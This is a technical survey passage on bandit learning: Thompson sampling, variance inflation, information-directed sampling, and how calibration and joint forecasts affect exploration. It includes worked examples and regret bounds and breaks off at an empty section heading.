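Thompson sampling draws a model from the learner's posterior and takes the action that is best under that model, so it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) notes that some researchers call the method probability matching for this reason.

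Thompson sampling also avoids wasting tries on actions that have already done badly. Epsilon-greedy keeps choosing an action that has succeeded three times in 30 tries. With a uniform prior, the probability that this action's true success rate is above one half is about two in a million, so Thompson sampling almost never returns to it.

### Drawing coefficients when there are contexts

With contexts and linear rewards, the learner draws a whole vector of coefficients. If the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior is normal too, and it uses the same estimate $\hat\theta$ and matrix $V$ as LinUCB:

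$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\ \sigma^2V^{-1}\big),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a\ x_{t,a}^\top\tilde\theta_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $x_{t,a}$ describes action $a$ in the current context. The learner scores all the actions with the same draw, so the scores of two actions that share features rise or fall together. For most other reward models the posterior has no convenient formula, so practitioners sample from an approximation.

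In the earlier example of two messages, the familiar one had an estimate of 0.5 after 99 tries and the newer one an estimate of 0.4 after three. With $\sigma=0.5$, their draws have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25, so the newer message has the higher draw and is sent about 35 per cent of the time. One zero reward from the newer message lowers this to 22 per cent, and four in a row lower it to 5 per cent. LinUCB, with the constant used before, sent the newer message every time until the fourth zero.

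This difference matters when feedback arrives late. Suppose the app updates its model overnight and 1,000 users open it during the day in the same context. LinUCB would send all of them the newer message, because its scores don't change until the update. Thompson sampling would send it to about 350 of them. In 2011, Chapelle and Li did much to revive interest in Thompson sampling with simulations and data from display advertising and news recommendation. They found it less sensitive to delay than an upper-confidence-bound rule. Theory still lagged behind practice, and in 2012 they posed the method's regret bounds as an open problem.

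### Regret on average and regret in one world

Frequentist regret is the expected loss in one fixed world, with the true rewards held constant. Bayesian regret averages this loss over the worlds that the prior allows:

$$BR(T)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\text{prior}}\big[R(T;\theta)\big].$$

In the example with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the loss of 7 or 8 units is frequentist regret. Averaging the loss over every possible success rate for B, weighted by the prior, would give Bayesian regret. A low average can hide large losses at a few unlikely success rates, and it predicts actual losses well only if the prior is reasonable. A hospital that runs one trial might care more about the frequentist guarantee, while a company that launches thousands of small experiments and can base its prior on past ones might accept the average.

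Matching makes Bayesian regret easy to bound. Let $U_t(a)$ be any upper confidence limit computed from the data so far. The chosen action and the best action have the same distribution given those data, so $U_t(a_t)$ and $U_t(a^*)$ have the same expected value. For mean rewards $\mu(a)$, the expected loss in a round is therefore

$$\mathbb E\big[\mu(a^*)-\mu(a_t)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\mu(a^*)-U_t(a^*)\big]+\mathbb E\big[U_t(a_t)-\mu(a_t)\big].$$

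When the limits hold, the first term is at most zero and the second is at most the width of a confidence interval. The argument is the same as for optimism, except that the learner never has to compute the limits. With $d$ features, this argument gives Bayesian regret of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, which Russo and Van Roy proved in a separate 2014 paper.

Frequentist results depend more on the setting. For $K$ actions without contexts, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. For linear rewards, the best general bound grows like $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and requires a change to the algorithm.

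### Widening the posterior

When the true coefficients are fixed rather than drawn from the prior, the matching argument no longer applies. The known proofs instead require that, in every round, with some constant probability, the sampled coefficients predict a reward for the best action at least as high as its true expected reward. If this happens often enough, the learner can't neglect the best action for long.

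*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) explains why random draws may rarely correct an underestimate of the best action when there are many features. In the worst case, the estimate can be too low by about $\sqrt d$ posterior standard deviations, while a draw typically moves it by only one. With 50 features, the draw might have to overshoot by seven standard deviations, which happens less than once in a trillion rounds. The standard remedy, variance inflation, multiplies the draw's standard deviation by about $\sqrt d$, and hence its variance by about $d$. The required overshoot is then one standard deviation of the wider draw, which happens about one time in six. But wider draws also cause more exploration, so the regret bound is $\sqrt d$ times larger than the one for OFUL.

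It was an open question whether linear Thompson sampling needs this change or whether the proofs were simply too weak. Hamidi and Bayati settled it with examples in which the uninflated version fails because its prior or its noise model is wrong. In one of them, the learner assumes that each of 600 coefficients comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the mean is really 1. It has three options:

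- Doing nothing always has a mean reward of 0.
- The bad action is worth about −14.
- The good action shares all the bad action's features and has 400 others, which bring its value to about +14.

The learner starts with the bad action one time in four. A reward near −14 then lowers its reward estimates for both actions to about −7, because they share features. The draw for the good action has a standard deviation of only about 1.6, so it is above zero about once in 250,000 rounds. In nearly all the remaining rounds the learner does nothing, which gives it no information about the coefficients. The expected wait for the good action grows exponentially with the number of features, and regret grows linearly during the wait.

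Their other construction produces a failure even when the rewards contain no noise. The learner assumes noise, so it sets its first estimates to half the observed values. It then chooses one of two coefficients to observe again, tends to pick the one that looked better, and moves that estimate up towards its true value. Its estimates are therefore too high on average, by about 0.054 for each pair of coefficients. An action whose value is minus the sum of many coefficients then looks worse than it is. The error arises because the data contain less noise than the model assumes, so more careful measurement wouldn't fix it.

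These failures depend heavily on dimension. With six features instead of 600, the draw for the good action in the first example would still be above zero about one time in three. In the noiseless example, the average bias reaches three posterior standard deviations only at about 5,000 coefficients. A small linear model with a roughly correct prior therefore has little risk of these particular failures, and inflating its posterior would mostly add needless exploration. Hamidi and Bayati also prove that a smaller inflation is enough if the best action points in varied directions over time and no direction is much more uncertain than the others. In their simulation with 50 features and a correct prior, a version that widened the posterior more selectively performed much closer to the uninflated version than to the fully inflated one.

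*Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) also aims to reduce excess exploration. Its Sieved-Greedy rule discards actions with relatively low uncertainty and chooses greedily among the rest. In the paper's simulations, Sieved-Greedy outperformed the greedy rule, OFUL and Thompson sampling.

Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, gave variance inflation a more principled basis. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

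$$\pi_{t,\alpha}(\theta)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{s<t}p(r_s\mid x_s,\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

With normal noise and $\alpha=1/50$, fifty observations count as much as one ordinary observation. Once the data outweigh the prior, the posterior variance is about 50 times larger, which is the usual inflation for 50 features. With $\alpha=1/d$, Jaiswal and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\log T$ for a broad class of reward distributions, including many whose posteriors aren't normal.

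They also give a problem on which regret grows like $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ if $\alpha d$ stays bounded as the dimension grows. The extra $\sqrt d$ therefore comes from widening the posterior that much, and a better proof couldn't remove it. This doesn't show that the ordinary posterior, with $\alpha=1$, has the same extra factor, because the constant in the lower bound then shrinks exponentially with $d$.

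### An action worth taking only for what it reveals

Both optimism and Thompson sampling direct exploration towards actions that might be best. This sensibly avoids wasted tries if the only way to learn about an action is to take it. But suppose the health app could ask a user which of 100 kinds of reminder suits them. Asking would prompt less walking than the right reminder, so it is never the best action and neither method would choose it, even though the answer could save weeks of trial and error.

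Russo and Van Roy give an exact version of this problem. One of $K$ ordinary actions has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An extra action has a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. This reward is never more than 1/2, but observing it once identifies the good action.

Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because its posterior probability of being best is zero. An optimistic learner doesn't take it either, because an ordinary action that might yield 1 has a higher upper confidence limit. Both learners try the ordinary actions one at a time. With $K=100$ they lose 49.5 units on average, while a learner that started with the extra action would lose about 0.97. The extra loss comes from how the learners use the posterior and the confidence limits, which are perfectly accurate here.

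Russo and Van Roy propose information-directed sampling, which compares the cost of an action with how much it reveals. Let $\Delta_t(a)$ be the expected loss from taking action $a$ now. Let $g_t(a)$ be the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about which action is best, measured by entropy. In each round the learner picks probabilities $\pi$ over the actions that minimise the information ratio

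$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ and $g_t(\pi)$ are averages under $\pi$. For $K=100$, the extra action has an expected loss of 0.97 and an information gain of $\ln 100\approx4.6$, so its ratio is about 0.2. An ordinary action has an expected loss of 0.99 but a gain of only 0.056, which gives a ratio of about 17.5. Information-directed sampling takes the extra action first and the right action from then on.

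A short calculation links the ratio to regret. If it never exceeds $\lambda$, then the expected loss in each round is at most $\sqrt{\lambda g_t}$. The total information gained can't exceed the entropy $H(a^*)$ of the learner's initial beliefs about the best action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$BR(T)\le\sqrt{\lambda\,H(a^*)\,T}.$$

For rewards that vary by at most 1, $\lambda$ can be $K/2$ for any problem with $K$ actions, or $d/2$ for a $d$-dimensional linear problem. Thompson sampling satisfies the same bounds, so they don't show that information-directed sampling is better. Information-directed sampling does better in particular problems, such as the one with the revealing action.

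Information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose a shop can show a customer any number of products and the customer picks a favourite. Showing everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's tastes. An algorithm designed to seek all information about those tastes might hide the favourite product to find out the customer's second choice. Information-directed sampling avoids this because it counts only information about which action is best.

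A try can be valuable even if its result could not change the next choice. Suppose A succeeds half the time, and B succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4. The prior probability that B is the better action is 25 per cent. One success would raise B's estimated mean only to 0.5, so no single result could put B ahead of A. The knowledge-gradient rule values a try by how much it improves the next decision, so it never tries B. Over 10,000 rounds, it averages 625 fewer successes than always choosing the better action. Thompson sampling tries B with probability 25 per cent in the first round, and information-directed sampling does so with probability 50 per cent.

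In simulations by Russo and Van Roy, information-directed sampling outperformed both older methods even on standard problems that have no revealing actions. But it is harder to run because the learner has to compute the information gain for the available actions, which can be slow when there are many actions or the posterior is complicated. An inaccurate posterior also makes the computed gain unreliable.

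### When both rules stop testing too soon

An informative action can cause trouble even if the learner tries it. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) show this with a linear problem. In the version below, rewards have noise with standard deviation 1, the true coefficients are $(1,0)$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

| Action | Features | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
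| Best | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Informative | $(0,1)$ | 0 |
| Near miss | $(1-\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$ | $1-\varepsilon$ |

The near miss would beat the best action only if the second coefficient were above 0.5. Each try of the informative action measures that coefficient directly and adds 1 to the regret. Ruling out values above 0.5 takes about $8\ln T$ tries, so the regret is about $8\ln T$.

An optimistic learner tries the informative action only while that action might be worth more than 1. With a tight confidence limit, it stops after about $2\ln T$ tries. It must then learn the rest from the near miss, which reveals very little about the second coefficient because its features are almost the same as the best action's. This takes about $1.5\ln T/\varepsilon^2$ tries, each adding $\varepsilon$ to the regret. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of the learner's regret to the lowest achievable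 regret grows without bound. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this for standard optimistic methods and argue less formally that Thompson sampling fails for the same reason.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a million rounds, these formulas give a loss of about 2,100 units for the optimistic learner and 110 for the efficient one. But over 10,000 rounds, a learner that chose the near miss every time would lose only 100 units, compared with about 74 for thorough testing. The flaw therefore matters mainly in long runs, and it is compatible with the good worst-case bounds of both methods. Lattimore and Szepesvári's own algorithm achieves the best possible long-run rate, but they call it "extraordinarily naive" and don't claim it works well over short horizons.

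*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found that, in simulations, its algorithms had much lower regret than LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling, and that one was comparable to a version of information-directed sampling.

### When information expires

So far we have assumed that the true mean rewards stay fixed, so anything the learner discovers remains useful until the end. In practice, rewards can change as news becomes outdated or people get tired of reminders. The value of trying an action then depends on how long the result will remain relevant.

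In an extreme case, A succeeds with probability 0.6 in every round, while B's success rate is redrawn each round uniformly from 0 to 1. B succeeds half the time on average, and past results don't help predict its next rate, so the learner should always choose A. Thompson sampling with a correct posterior still draws a rate above 0.6 for B in 40 per cent of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this yields on average 400 fewer successes than always choosing A. An optimistic learner with a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.95 for B's current rate would choose B every time and get 1,000 fewer. Both learners keep exploring B even though its rate will have changed by the next round. Information-directed sampling also needs a modified ratio here that counts only information that will help with later choices.

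Slow change creates the opposite problem. Suppose A's known success rate is 0.5 and B has succeeded 400 times in 1,000 tries, but B then improves to 0.6. A learner that assumes fixed rates would draw a value above 0.5 for B only about once in ten billion rounds, so it would almost certainly never detect the improvement. A common fix is to discount old data, for example by multiplying the counts of successes and failures by 0.99 every round, which limits the learner's memory to roughly the last 100 rounds. The posterior for a neglected action then widens until the learner tries it again. The discount should match the speed of change, because a short memory causes constant retesting and a long one leaves the learner relying on outdated results.

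## What calibration means for a learner that chooses its own data

Optimism and Thompson sampling both act on probabilities that the learner computes. If the health app's model gives a new prompt a 25 per cent chance of being better than silence, Thompson sampling sends that prompt in a quarter of rounds, whether or not the figure is right. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rained after each stated probability. A bandit learner is harder to check, because people use "calibration" for several properties and because the learner observes only the outcomes of its own choices.

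### Calibration and sharpness

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give a definition for events and another for quantities. For an event such as a walk, let $H(X)$ be the probability that the forecaster states in context $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The forecaster is calibrated if

$$P\big(Y=1\mid H(X)=p\big)=p\quad\text{for all }p.$$

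Among all the rounds with a forecast of 0.8, the user walks in 80 per cent. For a quantity such as the number of steps, the forecast is a whole distribution with quantiles $F_X^{-1}(p)$, and calibration means

$$P\big(Y\le F_X^{-1}(p)\big)=p\quad\text{for all }p.$$

So 90 per cent of step counts fall below the stated 90 per cent quantile.

The quantile definition can hide poor forecasts because it averages over all of them. Suppose the app's 90 per cent intervals contain 98 per cent of outcomes in 900 rounds with a familiar message, but only 18 per cent in 100 rounds with a new one. That makes 882 plus 18, or 900 hits in 1,000 rounds, so the intervals meet the definition even though they usually miss for the new message. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) describes a stronger condition called distribution calibration, which requires that outcomes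 follow the forecast distribution across all rounds with that same forecast. This would expose the problem if the two messages had different forecasts.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless for choosing an action. Suppose the app prompts at random in half its rounds, and that the prompted and unprompted rounds are each split evenly between midday and evening. After a prompt, users walk 30 per cent of the time at midday and 70 per cent in the evening. Without one, they walk 40 per cent of the time at both times of day. The table shows three forecasters, all perfectly calibrated on these data, and the reward from always taking the action with the higher forecast.

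| Information used | Forecasts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 every time | 0.45 (all ties) |
| Action | 0.5 for a prompt, 0.4 for silence | 0.50 |
| Action and time of day | 0.3 or 0.7 for a prompt, 0.4 for silence | 0.55 |

The forecaster that always states the average gives both actions the same value, so its forecasts can't help the app choose between them. It lacks sharpness, which measures how concentrated the forecasts are. For events, sharp forecasts are close to 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) notes that a weather forecaster who uses only long-run averages can be as well calibrated as a perfect model of the atmosphere, and that the two differ only in the information they use. The usual advice, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) takes from Gneiting and colleagues, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Noise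 limits how sharp a calibrated forecast can be. For a fair coin, it can be no sharper than one half.

Calibration gives some decision makers a strong guarantee. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30 per cent will, with calibrated forecasts, suffer on average exactly the loss the forecasts imply. No other rule based on the forecasts alone would do better. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls these guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets". They apply when the action doesn't change the outcome, as with umbrellas and rain. In a bandit, each action has its own outcome, and the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chooses.

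### Three properties with one name

A claim that a bandit learner is "well calibrated" can mean any of three things:

| Property | What would test it | Rules that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward forecasts match frequencies | Outcomes of single tries | Greedy, epsilon-greedy |
| Intervals cover the unknown mean reward | The true means, known only in simulations | UCB1, LinUCB, OFUL |
| Joint forecasts match the dependence between outcomes | Outcomes of several tries together | Thompson sampling, information-directed sampling |

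A greedy learner needs even less than calibrated forecasts, because its choice depends only on which action has the highest forecast. An optimistic learner needs upper limits that hold in every round, on data it chose itself, which is why the earlier bounds for adaptive data were necessary. Thompson sampling needs a posterior over mean rewards, which determines the joint forecast for any number of future tries.

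Intervals for a reward and intervals for its mean are easy to confuse. Suppose an action's rewards are normal with standard deviation 1 and the learner has tried it 100 times. A 90 per cent interval for the mean extends about 0.16 either side of the observed average, and a 90 per cent interval for the next reward extends about 1.65. The interval for the mean will contain the next reward only about 13 per cent of the time, even though it is correctly calibrated for the mean. After 10,000 tries, the interval for the mean is ten times narrower, while the interval for the next reward has hardly changed.

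A correct posterior also doesn't guarantee coverage in every world. With a uniform prior on a success rate, a central 95 per cent posterior interval contains the true rate in 95 per cent of worlds drawn from the prior. But if the true rate is 0.999, the interval never contains it after ten tries, because its upper end is at most 0.998. Success rates that high are rare under the prior, so average coverage is still 95 per cent. Bayesian and frequentist regret differ in the same way, since Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior and frequentist regret is measured in a fixed world.

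### Two beliefs about one coin

In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) use a coin example to show why forecasts of single outcomes are not enough. One agent believes the coin lands heads with a known probability of 2/3. Another believes the coin always lands the same way, and gives "always heads" a probability of 2/3. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, so their marginal forecasts, which concern one outcome at a time, are identical.

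Suppose there are 900 such coins. If someone tosses each coin once, both agents predict about 600 heads. If someone tosses each coin twice, the agent who believes in a known bias predicts about 400 pairs of heads, 100 pairs of tails and 400 mixed pairs. The other agent predicts 600 pairs of heads, 300 pairs of tails and no mixed pairs. These two-toss predictions are joint forecasts, which concern several outcomes together.

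Cross-entropy, a standard measure of forecast quality, shows the same thing. It is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If the coins always land the same way as each other, both agents score 0.64 on single tosses. On pairs, the agent who believes the coins always match still scores 0.64, while the other scores 1.27.

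Joint forecasts reveal epistemic uncertainty because an unknown success rate links the outcomes of different tries. If a coin has an unknown probability $p$ of heads, and tosses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent once $p$ is known, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The right-hand side is the epistemic part of the variance of one toss. It is zero for the agent who is sure of the bias and 2/9 for the other agent, whose uncertainty is all epistemic.

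The agents also learn differently from one head. The agent who is sure of the bias keeps its forecast at 2/3, while the other raises its forecast to 1. A program that had stored only the number 2/3 would have no basis for choosing between these updates. Wen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for learners that update their parameters one observation at a time and don't go back to old data. To keep the total error of its marginal forecasts within $\epsilon$ of perfect inference, such a learner must retain all but $\epsilon$ units of the information its data provide about the joint distribution of future outcomes.

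Dependence between options matters too. In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a user who is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Two mild films each please a user of one taste with probability 0.73 and a user of the other with probability 0.5, which averages about 0.62. Two distinctive films each please the user with probability 0.5, but one suits the first taste almost perfectly and the other suits the second. The mild films have higher marginal forecasts, but together they leave the user with nothing to enjoy more than 10 per cent of the time, while the distinctive pair almost never does.

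### A hundred actions with the same forecast

The coin problem becomes a bandit problem if the learner chooses which coin to toss. Wen and colleagues consider $K$ actions, of which $K-1$ are coins that the learner knows are fair. The remaining action either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 0, with equal probability. The marginal forecast for every action is 0.5, which is perfect given what the learner knows.

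With $K=100$, a learner that sees only these forecasts and breaks ties at random tries the unknown action with probability 1/100 per round, so it takes about 100 rounds on average to try it. If it broke ties by taking the first action in a list, and that action was a fair coin, it would never try the unknown action. Thompson sampling draws a success rate of 1 for the unknown action half the time and tries the action whenever it does, so it takes about two rounds on average. One try reveals the action's success rate. Expected regret over a long run is about 25 units for random tie-breaking and half a unit for Thompson sampling.

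An optimistic learner does even better. Its interval for the mean reward is the single point 0.5 for each fair coin and 0 to 1 for the unknown action, so it tries the unknown action immediately and loses a quarter of a unit on average. Valid intervals for the means therefore also supply the information that marginal forecasts lack. Intervals for the next reward don't, because all 100 would have to include both 0 and 1.

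Experiments also support the importance of joint forecasts. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested six kinds of neural network, some of them built to make good joint forecasts, in a simulated bandit with 1,000 actions and 50,000 rounds. Performance in the bandit, measured by regret, had a correlation of −0.01 with the quality of the networks' marginal forecasts on a separate set of prediction problems, and 0.73 with the quality of their joint forecasts. The contrast may exaggerate how little marginal quality matters, because after tuning most of the networks made about equally good marginal forecasts, which therefore couldn't explain differences in their regret. Another limitation is that the simulated rewards came from the same kind of random network as the prediction problems.

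### How forecast errors enter the regret

Wen and colleagues turn the link between joint forecasts and regret into a theorem for $K$ actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The prior can be anything, including one under which a try of one action is informative about others. Their version of Thompson sampling doesn't need a posterior, only a forecaster that can generate imaginary data. In each round:

1. The forecaster generates $\tau$ imaginary outcomes for every action.
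2. The algorithm draws a set of success rates from the distribution that the prior and these imaginary outcomes imply.
3. It takes the action with the highest rate in the draw and updates the forecaster with the real outcome.

Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the forecaster's error in every round, measured by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct joint forecast, given the data so far, and the one that the forecaster actually uses. Then the Bayesian regret satisfies

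$$R(T)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12KT\log K}+\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\right)T.$$

The square-root term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. It follows from the earlier information-ratio bound when $\lambda=K/2$, because the entropy of beliefs about the best of $K$ actions is at most $\log K$.

The term with $\tau$ arises because a finite set of imaginary outcomes doesn't fully determine which action is best. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore lose up to $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ per round on average, though this loss approaches zero as $\tau$ grows.

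The term with $\epsilon$ accounts for the reward lost to wrong forecasts. Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two probability distributions using their Kullback–Leibler divergence. It implies that an error of $\epsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ in total. Because rewards are at most 1, the error reduces the expected reward in each round by at most the same amount.

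Both of these terms are linear in $T$ because the theorem holds $\tau$ fixed and requires the error to stay below $\epsilon$, but doesn't require it to fall as data accumulate. After a million rounds the forecaster may still be as wrong as it was at the start, and the learner may still be incurring regret as a result. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that every such learner has linear regret. If the error in round $t$ fell like $1/t$, the same proof would give a term of order $\sqrt T$ in place of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}\,T$.

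With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the square-root term, which is the loss from learning, is about 339 units. A forecast error of $\epsilon=0.01$ adds 1,414, and $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0006 to add less than the square-root term. The term with $\tau$ is often very loose. In the example with 100 actions, two imaginary outcomes per action are enough to single out the unknown one, but for $\tau=2$ the theorem allows a loss of 50 units per round, even though the maximum possible loss in a round is 1.

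### Calibrated on which data?

The error $\epsilon$ covers the outcomes of all $K$ actions, so a learner can't measure it from its own log, which only has outcomes for the actions it chose. For example, the greedy learner that got stuck on action A would pass any calibration test on its log. Such a test measures average accuracy over the contexts seen and the actions chosen, which is weak evidence of accuracy on the actions avoided.

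*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) trains a small language model to pick the right answer from a list, using records of whether each chosen answer was right. Training minimises the squared error $(r-p_a)^2$, where $p_a$ is the model's probability for the chosen answer $a$ and $r$ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 otherwise. For any context and answer, the average error is lowest when $p_a$ equals the true probability that the answer is right. This holds even for answers the logging policy rarely chose. Answers it never chose contribute nothing to the error, so the log does not constrain the model's probabilities for them.

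This reasoning assumes a model flexible enough to fit every action. A limited model has to trade errors on some actions against errors on others, and it will favour the actions that are common in the log. One correction divides each score by $q(a)$, the probability with which the logging policy chose the answer. On average this gives

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim q}\left[\frac{(r_a-p_a)^2}{q(a)}\right]=\sum_a(r_a-p_a)^2,$$

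so every action counts equally, where $r_a$ is the outcome that $a$ would have had. But an answer with a probability of 1 per cent then has a weight of 100, and a few unusual outcomes can dominate the fit. Yuan found no gain from the weights in an experiment with simulated feedback on bank customers' queries.

In that experiment, discarding failures made the model's high-confidence answers less reliable. The model that learned only from confirmed successes gave 91.6 per cent of its answers with confidence above 0.95, but only 94.2 per cent of those were right. The model that also learned from failures gave 74.3 per cent of its answers with that much confidence, and 98.6 per cent of those were right. These figures come from one training run of each model.

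Choosing the action with the highest estimate also tends to select an overestimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten actions all succeed half the time and the learner has tried each 100 times. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest of the ten is about 0.577 on average. The learner therefore forecasts about 58 successes in the next 100 tries of its chosen action, but gets 50 on average. With 100 actions, the highest estimate would average about 0.625. A posterior computed from the right prior avoids this bias because its means remain correct given all the data, including which action came out on top. In this example, it would pull the extreme estimates back towards the rest.

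Decision calibration addresses this problem by requiring forecasts to be unbiased given the action they lead to (*Collaborative Prediction*, 2025). The ten unbiased estimates would fail this requirement, because whichever action the learner picks has a forecast that is too high. According to *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025), decision-calibrated forecasts let a decision maker correctly judge, on average, the value of the actions it took and of those it would have taken under a different rule. A bandit log can be used to check only the forecasts for actions taken.

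The errors that can't be detected from the log also last longest. A learner tends to choose actions it overestimates, which gives it the data to correct those estimates, but it collects little data on actions it underestimates. In the example, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 0.423, and a greedy learner would have little reason to try that action again. To test its forecasts for actions it would normally avoid, a learner has to take some of them, for example by choosing at random in a small share of rounds.

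### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction builds intervals that contain the next outcome with a stated probability, whatever the model or the shape of the noise. In its simplest form, one fits a model on part of the data and records the sizes of its errors on the rest. With 99 such errors and a target of 90 per cent coverage, the interval is the model's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the new case is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

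The guarantee doesn't require a correct model, but it holds only on average over cases, so intervals can be too narrow for one kind of user and too wide for another. The intervals are also for a single future reward, not the mean reward. A learner that chooses actions based on earlier rewards generally breaks exchangeability, as Cuonzo and Deliu (2026) acknowledge in *Conformal Bandits*.

Some newer methods do not assume exchangeability and guarantee coverage only in the long run. One of them, adaptive conformal inference, enlarges its next prediction set after a miss and shrinks it after a hit. Long-run coverage alone is a weak property. A method that returned every possible outcome in nine rounds out of ten and nothing in the tenth would be useless but still have exactly 90 per cent coverage. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*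 (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) therefore penalises large sets as well as misses. It still achieves the target coverage in the long run, even though the learner sees the true answer only if its set contained it.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that gets no feedback on the predictions it issues, but can decline to predict and request the true answer instead. The method makes these requests at random in a share $T^{-1/3}$ of rounds, which is 1 per cent over a million rounds, and its expected coverage falls short of the target by an amount of order $T^{-1/3}$. The requests take up few rounds, and the need for them supports the case for random checks. But the coverage guarantee is again an average over rounds, so it doesn't ensure coverage for any particular kind of case.

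Cuonzo and Deliu use conformal intervals to explore. Their learner computes an interval for the next reward of each action and picks the action whose interval has the highest upper end. They simulated three actions, the best with a mean reward of 0.01 and the others with a mean of 0. In the normal case, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The target coverage was 80 per cent. Over 1,000 runs with normal rewards, the conformal intervals contained 80.1 per cent of the best action's rewards and about 88.6 per cent of the others', while UCB1's intervals contained 86.5 and 98.9 per cent. With heavy-tailed rewards, UCB1's coverage for the best action fell to 78.1 per cent. The conformal learners also had lower regret than UCB1 in every setting.

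These comparisons overstate the conformal method's advantage. UCB1's intervals are meant to contain the mean reward, so how often they contain individual rewards doesn't measure their validity. The researchers also scaled UCB1's bonus to a reward range of 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. With that bonus, UCB1 needs about $200\ln t$ tries to set aside an inferior action. With a bonus scaled to the actual noise, it would need about $8\ln t$. The best conformal variant overall ranked actions by the midpoint of the interval, which includes no bonus for uncertainty when rewards are symmetric. In a test on historical prices of ten exchange-traded funds, the optimistic conformal learner had a total return of 0.62 and UCB1 had 0.22, but holding the funds in equal amounts returned 0.68.

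The more serious difficulty is that the upper end of a reward interval mixes both kinds of uncertainty. In the simulations with normal rewards, all three actions were equally noisy, so with enough data the action with the highest upper end was also the one with the highest mean. Suppose one action has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With normal rewards and unlimited data, the upper ends of perfect 80 per cent intervals are 0.56 and 0.78. The learner would pick the worse action every time and lose an average of 0.1 per round, even though its intervals had exactly the coverage they were designed to have. Cuonzo and Deliu leave a regret theorem to future work. Any such theorem for the optimistic version would have to exclude cases like this.

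## What wrong uncertainty estimates do to exploration

A learner that misjudges its own uncertainty can be too sure or too cautious, and only excess caution tends to correct itself.

Suppose the health app has the correct figure for how often users walk without a prompt, which is half the time. A new prompt would raise this to 60 per cent, but it has started badly, with three successes in ten tries. With a uniform prior, the correct posterior gives the prompt an 11 per cent chance of being better than no prompt, so Thompson sampling sends it in about one round in nine. If a bug copies every row of the log ten times, the app counts ten tries as a hundred and puts the chance that the prompt is better at about one in 36,000. In three runs out of four, it won't send the prompt at all in the next 10,000 rounds. If the app instead counts each row as a tenth of an observation, it puts the chance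 at 40 per cent and sends the prompt that often. Within a thousand rounds it will usually favour the prompt.

If the prompt were really worse than silence, the cautious app would waste many rounds on it. But those rounds would produce a long series of poor results in its log, and these data would correct the excess caution, so the app would gradually send the prompt less. Overconfidence about a rejected action is harder to detect because no new data on that action arrive. The overconfident app's log therefore looks normal, like that of the stuck greedy learner.

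If this argument is right, a learner whose posterior is too narrow should collect bad data, and a learner whose posterior is too wide should collect good data but use it badly. An experiment can test both predictions.

### Distorting a posterior on purpose

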